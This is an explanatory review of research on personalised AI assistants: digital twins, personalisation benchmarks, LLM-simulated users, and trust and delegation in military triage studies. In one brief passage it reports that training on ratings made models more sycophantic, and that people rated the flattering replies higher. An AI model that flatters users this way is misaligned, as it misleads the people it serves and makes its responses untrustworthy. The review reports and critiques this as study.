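Adding hundreds of extra answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy, but it modestly improved correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. If everyone answers 4, 5 or 6, a model that always predicts 5 will be accurate, but its predictions don't distinguish between people. Correlation can miss a different error, since predictions that are all two points too high can still correlate perfectly with people's answers.

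Researchers can also calculate the correlation across one person's answers to many questions, as Park and colleagues did in their first version. This correlation is usually easier to raise, because a model can do well by predicting high answers to the questions where most people give them, so the correlation across people is the better test of tailoring. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports both.

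It is unclear why the two groups of researchers reached such different conclusions. Park and colleagues used a newer LLM, and their interviews covered many of the same subjects as the survey. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, which is closer to what happens when a user brings an unfamiliar decision to an assistant.

The digital twins also made choices that many of their owners would have rejected. In the study by Toubia and colleagues, participants considered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that would prevent a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of the people refused it, but only 4% of the twins did. If the twins had decided, more than nine in ten of the people who refused would have received the vaccine. The twins did better when judged by survival, an outside standard, but very poorly when judged by agreement with their owners.

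### Counting the feedback

A method that predicts well after 100 questions is of little use to someone who will answer only five. Researchers can plot accuracy against the number of questions to get a learning curve. The area under the curve, divided by the number of questions, gives the average accuracy along the way. These two invented methods show why it matters:

| Questions answered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average under the curve |
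|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 50% | 65% | 71% | 74% | 75% | 76% | 69.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 50% | 52% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 60.4% |

The yes-or-no questions do better after five answers, but the open questions are better for a user who might stop at any point. However, if an open question takes a minute to answer and a yes-or-no question takes ten seconds, then after one minute the open questions have reached 65% and the yes-or-no questions at least 80%. Measuring progress per minute, as Li and colleagues did in their interview experiment, accounts for this difference in answering time, though minutes don't fully capture effort either.

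Park and colleagues' results suggest that a fifth of an interview provides most of the gain in accuracy. When they randomly removed 80% of each transcript, equivalent to 96 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. That was still 7.8 points higher than using the most common answer. A real 24-minute interview might do worse, because random excerpts from a long one cover more of the person's life.

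The survey answers gave almost the same accuracy as the full interview, 69.3%, and the surveys took a median of 55 minutes. But the survey questions were more like the questions whose answers the model had to predict. An assistant that chooses flights would presumably learn more per minute from questions about flights.

### Calibration and the worst-served users

An assistant that decides when to ask for help also needs to know how likely it is to be right. It is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The Brier score measures errors in these probabilities:

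Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the model gave to an outcome, and o is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A wrong prediction made with 90% confidence scores 0.81, while one made with 60% confidence scores 0.36.

A model can be calibrated without knowing anything about the individual. If 75% of travellers choose the cheap flight, a model that gives everyone a 75% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.1875. If a model tailored to each person scored 0.15, its error would be a fifth lower. Park and colleagues make this comparison, using the share of participants who gave each answer as the baseline.

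Average results can hide users for whom the model decides badly, such as those in the permission study whose privacy statements made GPT-4o's decisions worse. Researchers should therefore report how many users get worse decisions with tailoring, and how much worse. They also need enough decisions from each user to tell a poor fit from chance. With ten decisions per person, a model that is right 70% of the time for everyone would still score 40% or less for about one person in 20.

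Low agreement may also come from the user's own inconsistency. When Park and colleagues made predictions from demographic facts, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the political groups they predicted best and worst. Interviews and survey answers reduced this gap to 5.2 points. Political groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently people repeated their own answers, so the remaining gap may not come from the model. But the same information widened the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often, from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

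### Comparing with an untailored model

To find out whether tailoring helps, researchers have to compare a tailored model with an equally good untailored one. Kirk and colleagues did this with people who had rated chatbots' replies two years earlier. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's pooled ratings and another to learn each person's preferences as well. They gave a third chatbot a description of the person in its prompt. The participants did not know which chatbot was which.

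| Chatbot | Favourite after one reply | Final rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Also trained on the person's own preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |

The fully personalised version scored 5.8 points higher than the original. Training on everyone's ratings gave three quarters of that improvement, and tailoring added only about 1.5 points. Comparing only the original and the fully personalised version would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to tailoring.

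Some of the improvement also came from longer replies. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Adjusting for length left the personalised version with an advantage, but removed most of the disadvantage of putting the description in the prompt. That chatbot used small models and basic prompts, so its poor result is weak evidence about written profiles in the leading assistants.

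Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic, and people again rated sycophantic responses higher, so a higher rating does not prove that a model meets its users' needs.

### What the benchmarks test

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. It contains 10,402 open-ended requests, each with eight good answers from leading models of the time. Each simulated user scores an answer by a weighted sum of the scores from ten existing reward models, with weights drawn at random for each user. These users disagreed more than LLMs playing characters did. A single answer won a majority of the votes on only about half of the requests, compared with almost 90% for the characters.

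The assistant receives one, three or five examples of a user's past judgements and has to write a reply that scores highly with that user. In another test, the examples are unrelated to the new request, and the assistant can use data from 10,000 earlier users. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B as the assistant, but no larger models. Examples of preferred answers helped more than pairs of preferred and rejected ones, and using data from earlier users gave a small improvement.

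Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. These users, like those in LoRe's tests, fit the assumptions of factored reward methods because of how they were built.

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) test whether a model given a written profile can pick the more suitable of two answers. They expanded 20 real profiles into 1,700 invented ones and used 200 of these for the benchmark. Nine annotators chose the better answer in each pair. The 8,298 pairs are grouped into easy, medium and hard, mainly by how similar the answers are and how much the annotators agreed.

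GPT-4.1 had the highest overall score, 80.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, scored 79.9%. No model scored above 72% on the hard pairs. Giving models the full profile helped, but giving them excerpts from the person's history worked about as well as giving them no information.

These scores measure how well a model predicts what annotators think would suit an invented person. The annotators agreed only moderately on the hard pairs, so 100% isn't a realistic target. On the easy pairs written for a specific user, a model could score 84% by always choosing the answer that a reward model scored as more verbose.

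Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to remove such shortcuts. For each of 2,830 questions, they had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that met the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the matching answers at least 4.8 out of 5 on those criteria and the other answers less than 1.5.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
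| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |

The models achieved these scores without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues explain that the personal criteria partly overlap with what most people want. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, with helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A score of 76% from a tailored model would therefore not show that it understood the user. Adding the user's history to the prompt lowered accuracy, but turning the history into a list of criteria first usually recovered the loss.

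The researchers also checked whether reward models that do well on the benchmark lead to better answers in practice. The rank correlation between benchmark score and answer quality was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to train another model. Both correlations were higher than those for earlier benchmarks, but they are weak and based on only six reward models.

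### Can an LLM stand in for the user?

Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, values and written preferences. It ranked the four chatbots after reading the person's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

| Who ranked the chatbots | Picked the person's favourite |
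|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person, judging by their own ratings | 68.8% |

The simulated users closed 17% and 34% of the gap between chance and the person's own consistency. Always naming the most popular chatbot would probably have matched the 32.3%, since it was the favourite of 31.8% of people after one reply.

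Still, the chatbots' overall popularity was almost the same with simulated users as with real ones (correlations of 0.98 and 0.99). Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in an average, so simulated users may be good enough for finding out which method most people will like, but not whether it fits each person.

GPT-4o also introduced a position bias. After its own conversations, it ranked the chatbot listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time. People showed only a slight preference for the last position. The researchers randomised the order, but in an experiment that always listed the personalised model first, this bias alone could make that model appear strongly preferred.

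GPT-4o is an old model, but studies of other simulators have found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLMs with 451 people, all playing customers helped by an AI agent, on 165 tasks. The LLMs gave more information at the start than people did, objected less often when something went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing the LLM that played the user shifted an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American and Indian English, so testing with them can hide poor service to particular groups.

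High satisfaction scores can result from how researchers describe the user. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* that describing simulated users as more active made them interact with items that did not match their tastes. Their satisfaction scores still rose, because they viewed more pages.

LLMs are more reliable judges when they have explicit criteria. In the study by Ma and colleagues, an LLM given the user's criteria preferred the same answer as human raters 97.5% of the time. But applying criteria is much easier than working them out. For example, an LLM judge can check whether a flight is nonstop without being able to tell whether the traveller would pay $750 for it.

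### Why tidy profiles make elicitation look easy

Simulated users are especially risky in tests of elicitation. Many researchers write a profile, have an LLM answer questions from it, and measure how much of the profile the assistant recovers. In their film experiment, Montazeralghaem and colleagues told the simulated user to look up each answer in the profile and reply "I don't know" if it wasn't there. They also trained the simulated user on questions and answers produced by the same process as the assistant's training data.

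Real people have no such list to consult, and their answers can be incomplete or contradict their later choices. "I don't know" is also more informative from a simulated user, because it means the profile contains nothing on the subject, so the assistant can move on. A real person who says it may still have a strong preference once they see the options.

Wrong answers can greatly increase the number of questions an assistant needs to ask. Ten yes-or-no questions with correct answers can identify one of 1,024 equally likely profiles, because each answer halves the number that remain. If one answer in five is wrong, each answer provides at most 0.28 bits of information instead of one, so identifying the profile reliably takes about 36 questions, even if the assistant chooses the best possible questions.

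*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that simulated users also exaggerated their preferences, which made those preferences easier to infer. They lacked the detail and motivation behind real people's preferences. An assistant may therefore need more feedback from real users than from simulated ones.

Better rules can make simulated users less forthcoming. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests shopping and travel agents with simulated users who reveal some preferences only when asked directly, and others only if the agent brings up the relevant feature. These users don't admit that they could compromise until the agent has trouble finding what they want. An agent therefore can't do well by asking one general question and waiting for the whole profile.

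These rules still assume that the user has the preferences and will state them accurately at the right moment. Researchers could test how much this assumption matters by asking a small group of real people the same questions and comparing the method's learning curves with real and simulated users. They could then make the simulated users omit preferences and contradict themselves as often as the real people did, and test the final method on new people.

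## Does a closer fit make people trust the model and delegate to it?

A model that fits someone well saves them effort only if they let it decide. People can often judge a delegate by its results, but some decisions have no result everyone would accept as right. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is studying whether people will hand such decisions to an AI system that decides as they would, in a programme called *In the Moment*.

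DARPA's In the Moment programme began with medical triage, where experts disagree about whom to treat first. Its second phase started in April 2025 and adds cyber security, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors. Researchers measure the traits that shape a person's decisions, then calculate an alignment score between the person and the system. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines "trust" in this programme as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system.

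### An experiment with 64 military medical staff

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and analysed the results of 64. They first measured four traits in each person:

- how much they take into account whether a patient is to blame for the situation;
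- how much they favour patients from their own unit;
- how much they protect their own safety;
- whether they would search for more patients or stay with the current ones.

The researchers then found the AI system settings closest to and furthest from the person's scores. Each participant saw triage decisions from an aligned system, a misaligned one and an untailored baseline. They rated their trust in each system and made forced choices about which one should decide. Kitware's aligned systems use the scoring method of Adams and colleagues.

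Participants trusted a system more when its decisions matched their own more closely. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems were matched on one trait and 0.23 when they were matched on several. Alignment also predicted delegation, with an odds ratio of 2.75. In forced choices between the aligned system and the baseline, "delegators" chose the aligned one 85% of the time. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on triage, reports the same relationship.

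The trait scores also predicted how people behaved in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients. This is some evidence that a short profile can describe a real medic. The earlier triage tests with written scenarios could not provide such evidence. McVay and colleagues list these effects but don't report their size.

### How strong is the effect?

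A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment explains about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22² = 0.048). This is compatible with the 85% because the two figures measure different things. Some people rate every AI system high and others rate every system low, which weakens the correlation. Suppose everyone rates the aligned system 0.45 points higher than the misaligned one, and ratings of the same system vary between people with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation is then only 0.22, even though everyone prefers the aligned system.

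An odds ratio of 2.75 means that each extra unit of alignment multiplies the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75. Someone who was equally likely to choose either system would then choose the aligned one 73% of the time. The size of one unit depends on the scale of the alignment score, so the 85% is easier to interpret.

The 85% figure shows which of the two systems people prefer, but not how often they would let a system decide for a real patient. The choice was forced, so a medic who would rather make the decision personally still had to pick one. The figure may also leave out people who were unwilling to delegate at all, since it describes the choices of "delegators".

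*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study with civilians, found a similar effect on trust. In the study, 263 people without medical training responded to triage scenarios, then saw a simulated decision-maker handle similar cases either as they had or in the opposite way. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. However, the trust survey included statements about whether the decision-maker shared the participant's approach to decisions, so some of the effect may only show that people noticed the agreement.

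### Trust and warranted trust

None of these results shows that the aligned system made good decisions. Medics will probably trust a system that shares their view on whether to favour their own unit, whichever view they hold. Systems aligned to medics with different views may treat the same patients in a different order, and the patients have no say in which medic's profile the system follows.

Trust is warranted if the system does well enough in the cases people hand over to it. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the aim as AI that people are willing to trust without being "foolish to do so". McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, also want researchers to test both whether aligned systems are better and whether users trust them more.

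People can place a lot of trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants had to tell enemies from civilian allies in a simulation, and a robot then gave them random feedback. They changed their answers often enough to lower their accuracy by about 20%, though they were more willing to change an answer that was initially wrong and less willing to change one that identified someone as a civilian.

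People who report less trust in a system don't consistently rely on it less, according to *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier studies. A developer who wants to know whether users depend on an assistant too much should therefore record which decisions users hand over to it and how those decisions turn out.

Delegating can also be sensible when the fit is poor. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* weighs a system's values against its accuracy and its reach (the range of actions it can take). Suppose a traveller searching alone finds a flight worth 7 to them. An assistant that cares slightly too much about price might still find one worth 8, because it can check every airline. The traveller should let it book the flight, but this doesn't justify trusting it with every decision. The paper concludes that delegating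 every decision requires nearly perfect alignment of values and complete confidence in the system's judgement.

### How people guess what a model can do

To delegate only the right decisions, people have to predict where a model will do well, usually from a few examples. In a 2024 experiment by Vafa and colleagues, participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, and could revise the estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question.

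For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations for the other. When it did, they relied on which questions seemed related and which seemed harder. A correct answer to an easy question barely changed their expectations for a hard one, but a wrong answer made them doubt the model on both. This is a reasonable way to judge a person, since someone who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do arithmetic. It works less well for LLMs. Llama 2 70B, for example, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then got a simple arithmetic problem wrong.

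Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how such misjudgements can make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it is always right. The same user sees the second model solve a hard problem and trusts it with all three subjects. If each subject comes up equally often, the second model is wrong a third of the time.

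Their finding that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences is weaker than it sounds. They scored eight LLMs by how well people's confidence matched the models' performance. GPT-4 scored highest for users who would delegate a question at more than 50% confidence and lowest for users who required 99%, but all eight scores at the 99% level were between 0.379 and 0.392. The researchers also estimated people's confidence with a small language model trained on the survey, instead of asking people about each LLM.

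These questions all had correct answers. With personal decisions, users also have to predict which option the model will prefer.

### Expecting the model to choose as you would

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested such predictions with 300 Americans. Participants first made choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing with strangers and strategic games. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user and earned a bonus if they were within 10% of its average choice. GPT-4o received no information about the participants. These are some of the averages, in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each:

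| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of 100 to bet on a 35% chance of tripling it | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| How much of 200 to bet on a 50% chance of getting 2.5 times as much | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| How much to demand in 60 days instead of 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| How much of 100 to give to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |

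In all nine problems that people faced themselves, their average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to their own average choice than to GPT-4o's. In the first bet, people expected GPT-4o to take more risk than they did, but it took far less.

Individuals also expected GPT-4o to share their tastes. In every problem except one with only two options, someone who chose 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would choose 3.5 to 4.9 tokens more. Generous people also expected more generosity from GPT-4o in a new sharing problem, so they were not simply repeating earlier answers.

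People who used AI more often did not make more accurate predictions. A second group of 300 people predicted other people's choices and assumed about as much similarity to themselves as the first group did. Their average predictions were more accurate because other people's choices really were closer to their own.

### How a better fit can leave someone worse off

He and colleagues use a simple model to show how these mistakes affect delegation. The loss from a decision is the square of its distance from what would be best for the user. If a model's choices differ from what suits the average person by b, and the user's taste differs from the average by θ, delegating loses b² + θ² on average, provided that the model's bias has no consistent direction. The user, however, expects to lose:

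r² · b² + (1 − ρ)² · θ²

Here r is the share of the model's bias that the user anticipates, and ρ (rho) is how much the user assumes the model shares their taste. A user with accurate expectations has r = 1 and ρ = 0.

Suppose the user can also stick to a default choice, for an average loss of 4, or study the options, for a loss of 5 in effort. The first two rows below assume an unbiased model and ρ = 0.4. The last two assume a user with average taste and r = 0.5.

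| Situation | Expected loss from delegating | Actual loss from delegating | What the user does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste differs from the average by 3 | 3.24 | 9 | Delegates | Loses 9 |
| Taste differs from the average by 4 | 5.76 | 16 | Keeps the default | Loses 4 |
| Model's bias is 5 | 6.25 | 25 | Keeps the default | Loses 4 |
| Developer reduces the bias to 3 | 2.25 | 9 | Delegates | Loses 9 |

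The person with the more unusual taste does better, because they can tell that the model won't suit them. In the last row, the developer has improved the model, but this leaves the user worse off because the model now seems good enough to delegate to when it isn't. Reducing the bias further, to below 2, would make delegating better than the default.

In the experiment, people anticipated even less of the model's bias than this example assumes, with estimates of r between 0.08 and 0.20. But nobody delegated anything, so the losses are the theory's prediction. He and colleagues also think newer models may come closer to what people on average expect of them.

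Tailoring a model to each user could make their expectations of it more accurate, because it would choose more as they do. But users may also expect this in decisions that the tailoring doesn't cover. For example, a traveller whose assistant has booked five good flights may assume that it would also invest their pension at a level of risk they would accept, although it has learned nothing about that.

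### Making decisions easier to predict

Explanations are the most common remedy, but the evidence for them is weak. Smith and colleagues showed some participants the reasons for each triage decision, let others click a button to see them, and gave a third group no reasons. The odds of a higher trust rating were 36% lower without explanations than with the button, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

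In Smith and colleagues' study, leaving out the explanation lowered the odds by 36% when participants disagreed with the decision and by about 10% when they agreed. The difference between these effects wasn't significant, so the study doesn't show who benefits from explanations. Smith and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations helped most when participants already agreed, which is the opposite of the pattern in their estimates.

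An explanation can also increase trust without making the model's next decision easier to predict. In the permission study by Groschupp and colleagues, users often came to prefer GPT-4o's choice after reading its reasons, but nobody tested whether they could then predict what it would decide for another app.

Another option is to make the decisions simpler. *Making AI More Trustworthy and Morally Aligned by Integrating Human Cognition* proposes "cognitive bottlenecks", which make an LLM base its moral judgements on a few features that people also use. A user who knows those features has less to keep track of, although they still need to know how the system weighs them.

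A preview shows the user what an assistant would decide before they let it act. McVay and colleagues' participants had something similar, and they usually picked the system that matched them. But a few matching decisions are poor evidence of a close fit. An assistant that agrees with a user 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of matching them in five previews in a row. The user would need to see 29 matches in a row to rule out an agreement rate of 90% or less with 95% confidence.

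A developer can make previews more informative by choosing cases where the assistant might go wrong. For a traveller, these could include a trip paid for by an employer or a cheap flight that lands at 4 a.m. Showing only ordinary bookings would encourage the kind of overconfidence that Vafa and colleagues found.

An editable profile could help if users can see what their edits do. A traveller can't tell from a thrift score of 0.8 which flight they will get. If the assistant showed which of last year's bookings would change at 0.6, the traveller could check whether the score means what they think it does. The profile must also determine the decision, as it does in the method of Adams and colleagues. If it is only part of an LLM's prompt, the user could edit it correctly and still get a decision they didn't expect.

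These studies don't show whether explanations, previews or profiles help people predict the assistant's decisions. He et al. asked participants for predictions but gave them none of these aids, while Smith et al. provided explanations but measured only trust. A direct test would give each aid to a different group and have everyone predict the assistant's decisions in new cases. It should include cases where the assistant disagrees with the user, since people who just predict their own choice will be right whenever it agrees.

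An assistant could run the same test in everyday use. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI systems should estimate how much their users overtrust them and counteract it if necessary. Before taking over a new kind of decision, an assistant could ask the user to predict its choice in two or three cases. If the predictions were wrong, it could keep asking for approval. The predictions would also give the assistant some feedback about the user's preferences, since people tend to predict what they would choose themselves.
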